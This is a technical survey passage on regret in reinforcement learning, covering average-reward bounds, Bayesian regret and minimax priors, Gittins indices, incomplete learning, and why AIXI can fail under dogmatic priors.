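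The agent has about SA/2 candidates for the special action, and it needs about q/ε² tries of each to tell q + ε from q. If ε is around √(qSA/T), T steps are too few to find the special action. Until the agent finds it, the loss per step is ε/q up to a constant factor, which adds up to order √(SAT/q) over T steps. Moving between the states of a pair takes about 1/q steps, so the diameter D is about 1/q and the total loss is of order √(DSAT).

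Jaksch and colleagues prove that every algorithm loses at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some environment when S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, raise the coefficient to between 0.0152 and 0.0291, depending on the size of the problem. With 40 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 64 and a million steps, this raises the lower bound from 2,400 to 3,200. Shihab and colleagues caution that a published rate does not show whether the constant in front is 3, 30 or 300, and that bounds with different logarithms or assumptions are not directly comparable. The comparisons below leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the rates differ but do not predict any agent's losses.

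In the ten-state example, √(DSAT) is about 22,000, a tenth of UCRL2's rate. UCRL2 loses a factor of √S because it guards against errors in the whole list of transition probabilities, when an agent needs only one number from each list to plan well, the expected bias of the next state. It loses another factor of √D because its analysis allows for a swing of D in future reward at every step, but these swings cannot all be large. Zamir and colleagues show that the variances of the next state's value add up to order HT over the stream, rather than the crude estimate of H²T.

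Bartlett and Tewari replaced the diameter with the span in 2009, and the lower bound also holds in the form √(HSAT). Zhang and Ji were the first to match it, up to logarithmic factors. They observed that an agent that knew the biases would face little more than a separate bandit problem in each state, so their algorithm estimates differences in bias from the agent's journeys between states. If an agent acts optimally on the way from s to s′, its total reward minus ρ⋆ per step equals h⋆(s) − h⋆(s′) on average. But the designer has to supply an upper bound on the span, and nobody knows how to carry out the algorithm's search for the best policy efficiently.

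Boone and Zhang removed both limitations. They keep UCRL2's optimistic planning but require its values to be consistent with the information about the biases gathered from the journeys. Zamir and colleagues then found a simpler algorithm, FOCUS, which plans with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T, adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, and caps every state's value at a fixed amount above the lowest value. Each time a count doubles, it recalculates the values until they settle. In an environment without randomness, its regret is of order HSA, about 500 in the example, regardless of the stream's length.

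| Source | Leading term | At a million steps | Steps until this term dominates | Needs the span? | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues | DS√(AT) | 224,000 | never optimal | no | yes |
| Zhang and Ji | √(HSAT) | 22,000 | about 10¹⁷ | yes | no |
| Boone and Zhang | √(HSAT) | 22,000 | about 10⁶⁴ | no | yes |
| Zamir and colleagues | √(HSAT) | 22,000 | about 500,000 | no | yes |
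| Zamir and colleagues | √(HSAT) | 22,000 | about 50,000 | yes | yes |

The table is for ten states, five actions, and a span and diameter of 10. A regret of 22,000 over a million steps is an average loss of 2.2% per step. Since regret grows with √T, halving the average loss takes four times as many steps.

### Burn-in and the value of knowing the span

The number of steps before a guarantee reaches the optimal rate is the algorithm's *burn-in*. Boone and Zhang's bound contains an additional term, HS^(5/2)A^(3/2)T^(9/20). This term grows more slowly than √T, so the bound's main term eventually overtakes it, but that takes H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, or about 10⁶⁴ in the example. An agent taking a billion steps per second would need more than 10⁴⁷ years. The bound becomes informative much earlier, after roughly 190 million steps. Until then, the additional term exceeds T, so the bound allows the agent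 to earn no reward.

FOCUS has a burn-in of HS³A steps if the designer knows the span and H²S³A if not. The difference comes from the cap on the values, which the designer can set from the span if it is known, or otherwise let grow with the length of the stream, as √(T/(S³A)). In the example, this growing cap reaches the true span of 10 at T = 500,000. For shorter streams, it may cut off the value of a state that is worth taking many steps to reach.

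The two-state example shows why any algorithm can lose reward by not knowing the span. In the fleeting version, an agent that knows the span is at most ½ can rule out the lasting version and stay in state 1 without losing anything. An agent that doesn't know this has to visit state 2 to check. If each attempt to leave state 1 succeeds one time in ten, the agent loses 4.5 on average by checking, because it spends ten steps at a loss of ½ each and then earns an extra ½ in state 2.

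The agent may not know how far away state 2 is, either. To have a good guarantee over a million steps, it must be prepared to travel for around √T = 1,000 steps, because if it gives up in the lasting version, it loses ½ per step for the rest of the stream. In the fleeting version, it loses about 500 by persisting that long. Zamir and colleagues extend this argument to prove that if the agent doesn't know the span, the additional terms in an optimal bound must grow at least as fast as H². These terms can grow in proportion to H when the span is known.

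*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) finds a similar penalty for bandits whose levers have hidden states. Regret can grow as slowly as log T when a bound on the span is known, but without a known bound, any algorithm that does well across all such problems must have regret that grows faster than log T.

This penalty disappears when the agent has a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action on request. In the two-state example, the agent can tell the versions apart with one query about staying in state 2, without travelling there. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, show that about SAH/ε² samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the optimal gain, whether or not the designer knows H. For ε = 0.01, the ten-state example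 needs about five million samples. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) removes the remaining logarithmic factors when the span is known. An agent cannot get around the problem by measuring the span first because, as Zurek and Chen note, estimating it to within a constant factor can take more samples than any polynomial in S, A and H.

Every bound so far contains the number of states, so none applies to a robot whose position varies continuously. In *NEORL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2024) extend optimism to such systems. They assume that a measure of the system's energy stays bounded on average under every permitted policy, which makes the long-run average cost independent of the starting state. The regret then depends on how hard the system's dynamics are to learn. A simplified version of their algorithm reached the optimal average cost in every simulation without resets, including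 those of a racing car and a soft robotic arm with a 58-dimensional state.

Limits on quantities such as average energy use add another difficulty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that earlier methods for weakly communicating problems with such limits either required too much computation or had suboptimal bounds.

### Regret from where the agent stands

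The discounted variant of regret that Zamir and colleagues also study, *γ-regret*, does without the weakly communicating condition. Let V⋆(s) be the highest expected discounted reward from state s, again scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

γ-Regret(T) = Σ [ V⋆(sₜ) − rₜ ], summed over t from 1 to T

where sₜ is the state the agent has reached at step t, from which the comparator restarts.

In a weakly communicating environment, ordinary regret and γ-regret are nearly equal when the discount factor γ is close to 1. At γ = 1 − 1/T, ordinary regret exceeds γ-regret by at most 2H, which is 20 in the ten-state example. Zamir and colleagues first bound the γ-regret of FOCUS, then use this relationship to derive their average-reward bounds.

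With a lower discount factor, an agent can have no γ-regret even if it never tries to reach better states. In the lasting version of the two-state example, trying to leave state 1 has a discounted value of 0.1γ/(1 − 0.9γ), compared with ½ for staying, so staying is better whenever γ is below 10/11. An agent that stays in state 1 for ever then has no γ-regret, although its ordinary regret grows by ½ at every step. Jaksch and colleagues describe the extreme case of γ = 0, where an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has zero γ-regret but may never reach the states with the best rewards.

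The two locking doors show how much loss the restart can leave out of γ-regret, even with γ close to 1. Behind the wrong door, the best continuation yields 0 and the agent receives 0, so the choice of door adds at most 1 to γ-regret, while ordinary regret grows to about T. The best possible worst-case rate for γ-regret, √(SAT/(1 − γ)), can therefore hold in every finite Markov decision process, including those with locking doors. For ten states, five actions and γ = 0.99, it is about 71,000 after a million steps. An agent that meets this bound makes good use of whichever room it is in, but it may have lost almost all the reward it could have earned by entering the wrong room.

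## How is low regret related to being optimal under a prior?

To connect regret with optimality under a prior, write out Bayesian regret and separate its terms:

Bayes(π) = Σ w(μ) · [V⋆(μ) − V(π, μ)] = Σ w(μ) · V⋆(μ) − V(π, ξ)

The last step uses Hutter's formula for a policy's value in the mixture. The remaining sum is the informed optimum averaged over the prior. It depends only on the environments and their weights, so the choice of policy doesn't affect it. Any increase in a policy's reward in the mixture therefore lowers its Bayesian regret by the same amount, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the least Bayesian regret. Bongole and colleagues prove this identity for a fixed number of steps, where the first term is the most a policy could earn if it could observe which environment it was in.

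For the two levers, the average informed optimum is 8 and the Bayes-optimal policy earns 7.7, so the least possible Bayesian regret is 0.3. The least possible regret can also be large. If the two locking doors are equally likely to lead to the good room, every policy earns about T/2 in the mixture, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and has a Bayesian regret of about T/2.

### Borrowing another algorithm's bound

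Suppose somebody proves that an algorithm π has a Bayesian regret of at most B. The Bayes-optimal policy π⋆ for the same prior and the same number of steps has no more regret than π, so B bounds its regret too. The reward that π gives up against π⋆ is also at most B:

V(π⋆, ξ) − V(π, ξ) = Bayes(π) − Bayes(π⋆) ≤ B

Worst-case bounds work as well, because an average over environments cannot exceed the largest value. Take the earlier class of environments with ten states, five actions and a span of 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, FOCUS loses at most about 22,000 over a million steps in each of them, so its Bayesian regret is at most 22,000 under any prior on this class. The Bayes-optimal policy for that prior then loses at most 2.2% per step on average. This follows without any analysis of how the policy explores, and even though computing it exactly would be hopeless. In the other direction,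 FOCUS makes no use of the prior, yet it earns at most 22,000 less than a planner who uses the prior perfectly and has unlimited computing power. (These bounds measure regret against Tρ⋆. The argument still holds, because the agent's policy cannot change that quantity either.)

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves a regret bound for posterior sampling in episodic problems. The bound holds under every prior, including priors under which experience in one state is informative about another. With S states, A actions and K episodes of L steps each, its leading term is √(SAL³K), up to logarithms. For ten states, five actions and 100,000 episodes of ten steps, this is about 71,000 over a million steps. The earlier bound for arbitrary priors was larger by a factor of √S, or about 224,000 here. The new bound also applies immediately to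 the Bayes-optimal policy for each prior.

### Unavoidable and avoidable regret

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, split an algorithm's Bayesian regret into two parts:

Bayes(π) = Bayes(π⋆) + [V(π⋆, ξ) − V(π, ξ)]

The first part is the reward the agent loses because it doesn't know the environment. Even a perfect planner would lose this much. The part in brackets is the reward the agent loses by acting suboptimally on what it does know. A better algorithm could avoid this second loss.

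The table gives the figures for the ten pulls, with equal prior weights on μ₁, where the uncertain lever always pays, and μ₀, where it never does.

| Policy | Regret in μ₁ | Regret in μ₀ | Worst-case regret | Bayesian regret | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the uncertain lever | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Never pull it | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
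| Try it first, then keep the better lever | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Try it first with probability 0.87, otherwise never | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In μ₀, posterior sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy both lose 0.6 by testing. Posterior sampling's avoidable loss comes from μ₁, where it loses 0.4 because it delays the test.

The unavoidable part of the regret depends on how quickly evidence arrives. With the noisy lever, it is 0.54, the difference between the average informed optimum of 7 and the best policy's 6.46. Less reward is available than with the original lever, but the agent loses more of it because one pull no longer resolves its uncertainty.

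Kleine Buening and colleagues also use the avoidable part to measure the damage from a wrong prior. If a designer gives μ₁ a probability of only 0.1, trying the uncertain lever first has an expected regret of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for never trying it, so the agent never tries it. If μ₁ in fact occurs half the time, the agent's expected regret is 2, and 1.7 of that is due to the designer's prior.

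### From the average to a single environment

An agent lives in one environment, so a low average is only useful if it implies something about each member of the class. Regret against the informed optimum is never negative. The term for one environment therefore cannot exceed the whole sum, w(μ) · R(π, μ) ≤ Bayes(π), and so

R(π, μ) ≤ Bayes(π) / w(μ)

For the Bayes-optimal policy with two levers, this gives a regret bound of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 in each environment. The policy's regret in μ₀ is exactly 0.6, so the inequality can't be improved in general.

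Dividing by w(μ) makes the bound weak when the class is large. With a thousand equally likely environments, a Bayesian regret of 22,000 over a million steps only limits the regret in any one of them to 22 million, which is more than the largest possible regret over that many steps. If the bound grows with √T, it takes about 500 million steps to fall below the largest possible regret.

Hutter derives a related limit on how far any other policy can improve on the Bayes-optimal one. If another policy does worse only in environment λ, by D, it can do better in environment η by at most D · w(λ) / w(η), where w is the prior weight of each environment. So no policy can do at least as well as the Bayes-optimal one in every environment of positive weight and better in one of them.

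### If a class can be learned, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it

For an endless stream of decisions with discounted rewards, we can study regret as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, so the reward lost during any fixed number of exploratory steps tends to 0 in this limit. A family of policies, one for each γ, *learns* a class of environments if its regret tends to 0 in every member as γ approaches 1. A class is *learnable* if some family learns it. The two locking doors are not learnable, since any policy has a regret of about ½ or more behind one of them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that every class of bandits is learnable, and that a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are.

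If a countable class is learnable and a prior gives every member positive weight, then the Bayes-optimal policies for that prior learn the class.

To prove this, number the environments μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and take a family of policies that learns the class. Let ε > 0. The prior weights add up to 1, so there is an N such that the environments after the Nth have total weight less than ε/2. Regret is at most 1, so these environments contribute less than ε/2 to the family's Bayesian regret. In each of the first N environments, regret falls below ε/2 once γ is close enough to 1. Since there are finitely many of them, one threshold for γ works for all N. Above that threshold, the family's Bayesian regret is less than ε.

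The Bayes-optimal policy for the same γ has no more Bayesian regret than this, so its Bayesian regret also tends to 0. Its regret in each environment μ is at most its Bayesian regret divided by the fixed positive weight w(μ), so this regret tends to 0 too, which completes the proof. Hutter proved the corresponding theorem for average reward over longer and longer streams.

The proof needs countability for two steps. The final division requires every environment to have positive weight, and only countably many environments can have positive weight, because at most n of them can have weight 1/n or more. The first half of the proof requires the environments outside some finite set to have negligible total weight. The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* handles this step by exchanging a limit and an infinite sum, which is valid because the prior weights bound the terms.

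The theorem doesn't require knowing which family learns the class, and it holds even if the prior is badly wrong about which environments are likely. But it gives no single rate that applies to all environments. An environment with a prior weight of one in a billion can have large regret until γ is extremely close to 1.

A low-regret guarantee also doesn't cover environments outside the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that knows one of its two actions is always worse. It takes the worse action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. In any bandit, chance soon breaks the pattern if the agent keeps repeating one action, so the agent loses very little and learns the whole class. In an environment that really does alternate, it takes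 the worse action forever. A Bayes-optimal policy can also fail outside its class. In another example from the same essay, the observations spell out false promises of later reward, and under a suitable prior the agent keeps choosing the worse action for a fixed fraction of its expected lifespan.

### Classes too large to count

Many ordinary problems fall outside the theorem. If a lever's success rate can be any number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many environments, and a smooth prior gives each of them zero weight. Vanishing Bayesian regret then does not guarantee that regret vanishes at any particular success rate. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) constructs a prior over two levers that excludes no region of possible payoff probabilities, yet in one particular environment every Bayes-optimal policy stays on the worse lever forever, at every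 discount factor above 0.

They also prove that, under a stronger condition on the prior, the largest regret of the Bayes-optimal policies over all the possible payoff probabilities tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. Their setting generalises bandits with finitely many payoffs and allows one action to be informative about another. The condition is that the prior has a density, relative to a reference prior, that stays between two positive constants. The reference prior is built from the same distributions that underlie the tables of counts in Bayes-adaptive planning. A uniform prior over all the success rates meets this condition. So in these problems, policies that are optimal under one fixed prior also meet the worst-case standard in the limit.

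A simple policy tries every action m times and then sticks with the one that has the best average so far. If the agent expects to last about n = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the trials lose payoff proportional to m. Later mistakes lose about n/√m, because an average of m payoffs is typically off by about 1/√m. Setting m to n^(2/3) makes both losses of order n^(2/3), and the Bayes-optimal policy cannot do worse than this on average over the prior. At γ = 0.999999, the loss is about 10,000 steps' worth of payoff out of a million, up to a constant.

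Fudenberg and He get from this average to the true environment by using the posterior weight of a small neighbourhood of the truth, rather than the weight of a single environment as in the countable proof. Their condition on the prior ensures that, with high probability, this weight never falls below a fixed positive level. The argument relies on each round starting afresh, so that an early mistake does not affect later payoffs. They do not obtain a sharp rate.

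### Worst-case regret and the least favourable prior

A policy's worst-case regret equals its Bayesian regret under the prior that is worst for it. An average cannot exceed the largest regret, and a prior that puts all its weight on the worst environment reaches it. Writing Bayes(π, w) to show the prior,

Worst(π) = max over w of Bayes(π, w)

An agent that wants the least worst-case regret is therefore in a game against an opponent who picks the prior after seeing the policy. One would expect the agent to do better if the opponent had to pick first. The *minimax theorem* shows that the order makes no difference:

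min over π of max over w of Bayes(π, w) = max over w of min over π of Bayes(π, w)

The left side is the lowest possible worst-case regret. The right side is the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy under the *least favourable prior*, the prior that makes this regret largest.

The right side cannot exceed the left, because a policy's average regret under any prior is at most its worst-case regret. The two sides are equal if there are finitely many environments, actions, observations and steps. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and any randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery over them. Bayesian regret is linear in both the lottery's probabilities and the prior's weights, so equality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result this way for Markov decision processes, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit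 Learning* (2023) does the same for bandits whose payoffs change over time.

We can check this directly with the two levers. Delaying the test or ignoring its result never helps, so only two deterministic policies matter: trying the uncertain lever first and then keeping the better one, or never trying it. If the agent tries the uncertain lever with probability q, its regret is 4(1 − q) in μ₁ and 0.6q in μ₀. Both are about 0.52 when q = 4/4.6, or about 0.87.

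Now the opponent chooses the prior, giving μ₁ probability w. Trying the lever first has a Bayesian regret of 0.6(1 − w), and never trying it has 4w. The agent will pick whichever is smaller, so the opponent does best by making them equal, at w = 0.6/4.6, or about 0.13. No policy has a Bayesian regret below about 0.52 under this prior, so none can have a worst-case regret below that.

An agent that ignores history can't get its worst-case regret below 2.4. Using the first payoff reduces it to 0.6, which is most of the improvement, and randomising reduces it further to 0.52.

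The example also shows why finding the least favourable prior does not quite solve the worst-case problem. At w = 0.13, trying the lever first and never trying it are both Bayes-optimal, but their worst-case regrets are 0.6 and 4. Achieving 0.52 requires choosing between them at random with the right probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that this can happen in general, and they find the same pattern in a small problem with two Markov decision processes, where the best worst-case policy mixes two Bayes-optimal policies and has the same regret under every prior.

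They also searched for least favourable priors by computer. With two levers that either succeed or fail and γ = 0.9, the least favourable prior they found treats the levers alike and puts slightly more weight on success rates near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior would. This prior changes with the discount factor and the number of levers. In problems with 16 possible environments and five steps, the policy built for the worst case had much lower worst-case regret than the policy optimal for a uniform prior. For streams of 1,000 steps, they could only approximate the solution, but the approximate policy was still the most robust of the three they compared across six priors.

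Bongole and colleagues extend the theorem beyond finite classes to any compact set of environments in which each policy's regret is bounded and varies continuously with the environment. The continuity condition holds when the number of steps is fixed and there are finitely many states and actions, because expected reward is then a polynomial in the transition probabilities.

The equality does not hold for the avoidable part of regret alone. An agent that sees the prior before choosing its policy can reduce that part to zero by following the Bayes-optimal policy. If the opponent chooses the prior afterwards, it can put all the weight on one environment, where every loss counts as avoidable. The best the agent can then guarantee with the two levers is again 0.52.

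Theorists use the link in both directions. To prove that no algorithm can beat some worst-case rate, they look for a prior under which every policy does badly. Jaksch and colleagues prove their lower bound by hiding one slightly better action among many, and choosing that action at random gives such a prior. Goo and Hong note that the same construction gives a lower bound on posterior sampling's Bayesian regret under the worst prior, though many priors are easier. In the other direction, a Bayesian bound that holds under every prior implies that some policy achieves the same bound in the worst case. The argument doesn't construct that policy or show that posterior sampling from one convenient prior would achieve the bound.

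### Bounds that use what the prior already contains

A worst-case bound is the same whether the designer knows nothing or nearly everything. A Bayesian bound can reward knowledge, by depending on the *entropy* of the prior. If p(a) is the prior probability that action a is the best one, the entropy is

E = −Σ p(a) · log p(a), summed over a

The entropy of the agent's prior over which action is best is zero if the agent already knows the best action. It reaches its maximum, log A, if all A actions are equally likely to be best.

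Russo and Van Roy connect entropy with regret in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). They define the *information ratio* at a step as the square of the expected regret at that step, divided by the expected reduction in entropy. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) interprets this ratio as roughly a price per bit of information. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, a step that reduces entropy by Iₜ on average has a regret of at most √(Γ · Iₜ). The agent cannot learn more than it initially did not know, so the Iₜ add up to at most E. For a given total, the sum of their square roots is largest when all the Iₜ are equal. Over T steps this gives

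Bayes(π) ≤ √(Γ · E · T)

For posterior sampling with A levers and payoffs between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most A/2. With ten levers, 10,000 pulls and no idea which lever is best, the bound is about 339. If the designer is 99% sure of one lever and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the bound falls to about 62. By the identity, both bounds also apply to the Bayes-optimal policy. Bongole and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum, log A, and use the minimax theorem to conclude that some policy has a worst-case regret over T pulls of at most √(A · T · log A / 2), which is also about 339 for ten levers and 10,000 pulls.

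*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) studies an agent that receives a recommended policy from a scientific model before it starts acting. Over long runs, the achievable regret scales with the square root of the entropy that remains after the recommendation. A recommendation that removes three quarters of the entropy cuts regret roughly in half. Posterior sampling comes within a factor of √(log K) of the lower bound, where K is the number of policies.

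However, entropy does not reliably indicate how much an agent must lose. For the two levers at equal odds, the bound is 2.6, while posterior sampling loses 0.50 and the best policy loses 0.30. At the least favourable prior, where the lever is probably bad, entropy is lower and the bound falls to 2.0, but the best policy's loss rises to 0.52. The agent is more certain about the best action there, but testing the lever and not testing it are equally good, whereas at equal odds it has good reason to test at once.

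The gap between the entropy bound and actual regret can be very large in larger problems. In *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a simulated online retailer draws one hypothesis about its market each season and follows the best plan for it. Over 500 seasons, the entropy bound is about 660,000, while the retailer's actual regret averages 109 over the prior. Dong and Van Roy explain part of such gaps in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018). When there are many possible environments, identifying the true one takes a great deal of information, but the agent can act well knowing it only approximately. Goo and Hong point out that a bound for all priors can also be loose because the largest information ratio and the largest entropy it combines may come from different priors.

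The bandit and retail bounds also assume that pulls or seasons are separate rounds. When the agent redraws its hypothesis mid-season, earlier draws affect the situation in which later ones take effect. *Learning to bid and bundle* reports no comparable bound for that version of the algorithm. The same problem arises at every redraw in a single stream without resets.

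## Can the best policy under a prior stay wrong for ever?

The theorem about learnable classes concerns the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An actual agent has one fixed γ, and a Bayes-optimal policy for that γ can settle permanently on a worse action. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

It happens with the two levers if the uncertain one is unlikely to be good. Suppose the stream is endless, γ is 0.95, and the prior gives only a 5% probability to μ₁, where the uncertain lever always pays 1. An agent that tries this lever once and then keeps the better one has an expected discounted reward of

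0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.95 × 0.6) = 0.5915

In μ₀ the first pull of the uncertain lever earns nothing, and the delay reduces the value of the steady lever from 0.6 to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Pulling only the steady lever is worth 0.6, so the Bayes-optimal policy does not try the uncertain one. Pulling the steady lever gives no evidence about the uncertain lever, so the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the uncertain lever is good, the agent loses 0.4 per step for ever.

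Under the prior, never trying the lever is the better choice, because its Bayesian regret is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, while trying it has a regret of 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. Testing becomes worthwhile for a more patient agent, once γ exceeds 0.55/0.57, or about 0.965. If the prior probability of μ₁ is 1%, the threshold is about 0.993, and at 0.1% it is about 0.9993. For any positive probability, some γ below 1 is high enough to make testing worthwhile, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. But for any fixed γ below 1, an agent whose prior gives μ₁ a low enough probability will never test the lever.

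### Trying and giving up

An agent can also try a good action, have bad luck, and stop using it. Rothschild (1974), in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, studied a shop that maximises expected discounted profit by choosing between two prices, without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. He proved that the shop eventually settles on one price, and that with positive probability this is the less profitable one. Two shops with identical customers can therefore settle on different prices, although both price optimally given what they have seen.

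The noisy lever from earlier has a success rate of either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal odds. With an endless discounted stream of rewards, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls it until failures outnumber successes by some number k, then switches permanently to the steady lever. If the noisy lever's success rate is 0.8, the probability that failures ever get one ahead is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The probability that they ever get k ahead, so that the policy abandons a good lever, is therefore (1/4)ᵏ.

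| Discount factor | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good lever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.4% |

Greater patience makes the best policy less likely to stay wrong for ever, but the probability is positive at every discount factor γ below 1. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to a wide class of discounted bandits with several arms.

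### The Gittins index

With several uncertain levers, the agent's hyper-state contains a belief about each of them. If each belief can take 21 values, as it did for ten pulls of the noisy lever, ten levers have about 1.7 × 10¹³ combinations. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found that the agent can ignore the combinations. It is enough to calculate one number for each lever separately, now called the *Gittins index*:

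g(b) = max over τ of E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) · r_τ] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here b is the belief about the lever, and τ is a rule for when to stop pulling it, based on its payoffs, after at least one pull. The index is the highest expected reward per unit of discounted time that the lever can give. It also equals the steady payoff that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payoff and pulling the lever.

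For the uncertain lever with prior probability p of being good, the best stopping rule is to stop after one pull if the payoff is 0 and otherwise never to stop. This gives

g = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − γ))

With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the untested lever's index is 0.51, which is below 0.6, so the agent stays with the steady lever. The expected payoff from the first pull of the untested lever is only 0.05. The rest of the index comes from the option to keep pulling it if it turns out to be good.

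By Gittins's theorem, always pulling the lever with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if discounting is exponential, the levers are independent under the prior, and beliefs about a lever change only when the agent pulls it.

Weber gave a short proof in 1992 that treats the index as a price. In the proof, a casino charges a fee for each pull. Each lever's fee starts at the lever's index and drops to the new index whenever the index falls below it. No policy makes an expected profit at these fees, so a policy's expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted fees it pays. A player breaks even by never leaving a lever while its index is above its fee.

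The fee on a lever can only fall, and its sequence of fees depends on that lever's payoffs, not on when the player pulls it. Since early payments count most, the total is largest if the player always pulls the lever with the highest fee. The index policy does this. It also keeps pulling any lever whose index is above its fee, because every other lever's index equals its own fee, and none of those fees is higher. Its reward therefore equals the largest possible total of fees, which no policy's reward can exceed.

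The policy maximizes expected discounted reward under the prior, but its undiscounted regret in a fixed environment can grow in proportion to the number of steps. In the noisy example with γ = 0.95, an agent facing a good lever has a 6.3% chance of eventually losing 0.2 per step, so its expected loss over a million steps is about 12,500.

Two changes to the index avoid this. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* replaces discounting with a known number of remaining pulls and proves regret bounds comparable to those of optimistic algorithms for normally distributed payoffs. With this change, the index policy is no longer exactly Bayes-optimal when several levers are uncertain. In *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, Gutin and Farias (2016) let the discount factor rise over time and use a simple upper estimate of the index. They prove that regret grows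 only logarithmically, with the best possible constant.

### AIXI and dogmatic priors

Patience helps with levers because a wasted pull does no lasting damage, but in a general environment one action can change everything that follows. *AIXI*, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior that gives every computable environment ν a positive weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Simple environments therefore get most of the weight.

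The class of all computable environments includes both versions of the two locking doors, so it is not learnable, and the theorem about learnable classes doesn't apply to AIXI. A less demanding standard ignores what the agent has already lost. Let V⋆(μ | h) be the highest expected discounted reward available in μ from history h onwards, and V(π, μ | h) the agent's own, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if the gap

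V⋆(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

tends to 0 as the history grows, in every environment of the class. As with γ-regret, an agent behind the wrong door loses nothing by this standard. AIXI still fails it. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, credit Orseau with the proof in 2013 that Bayesian agents are not asymptotically optimal in general.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed how badly the choice of prior can affect such an agent. Take a universal prior with mixture ξ, and any computable deterministic policy π, however foolish. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever once it deviates. Now form a new mixture:

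ξ′ = (1 − ε) · ν + ε · ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities to its observations, so it gets no evidence about which is right and their weights stay at 1 − ε and ε. Deviating yields nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε. Following π is worth the same in both environments, and if that is more than ε, the Bayes-optimal agent follows π. Leike and Hutter call such a prior *dogmatic*. It still gives positive weight to every computable environment, because ξ does.

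In the lever example, the dogma needn't be strong. If an agent assigns a 41% probability to the hypothesis that touching the uncertain lever ends all rewards for ever, then touching it is worth at most 0.59. The agent therefore keeps pulling the steady lever, whatever its other beliefs and for any discount factor below 1.

A pure forecaster recovers from a bad universal prior because it observes the outcomes that refute its errors. An agent's actions affect which outcomes it observes, and a dogmatic agent avoids the ones that would correct it. The construction tailors the prior to π, so it doesn't show that AIXI behaves foolishly with an ordinary programming language. But it rules out a proof that AIXI performs well with every universal language used to measure simplicity.

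### What it takes to keep exploring

An asymptotically optimal agent must never stop exploring, and each period of exploration must last long enough to reveal a delayed reward. Leike and colleagues measure this length by the *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 90 steps.

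Exploring for ever can also lose reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong form of asymptotic optimality, in which the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value tends to 0 with probability 1, and a weak form, in which only the gap's average over time must tend to 0. They prove that the strong form is impossible and that the weak form is possible under some kinds of discounting.

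The lever example shows why the strong form is impossible for deterministic policies. Suppose the uncertain lever pays nothing at first but may start to pay 1 at some later step k. If the policy stops testing the lever, there is an environment where the lever starts to pay just afterwards, and the agent loses 0.4 per step for ever. If the policy never stops testing, then in the environment where the lever never pays, each test creates a gap of at least 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 at γ = 0.95. This happens infinitely often, so the gap cannot tend to 0. The average gap can still tend to 0 if the tests become rarer.

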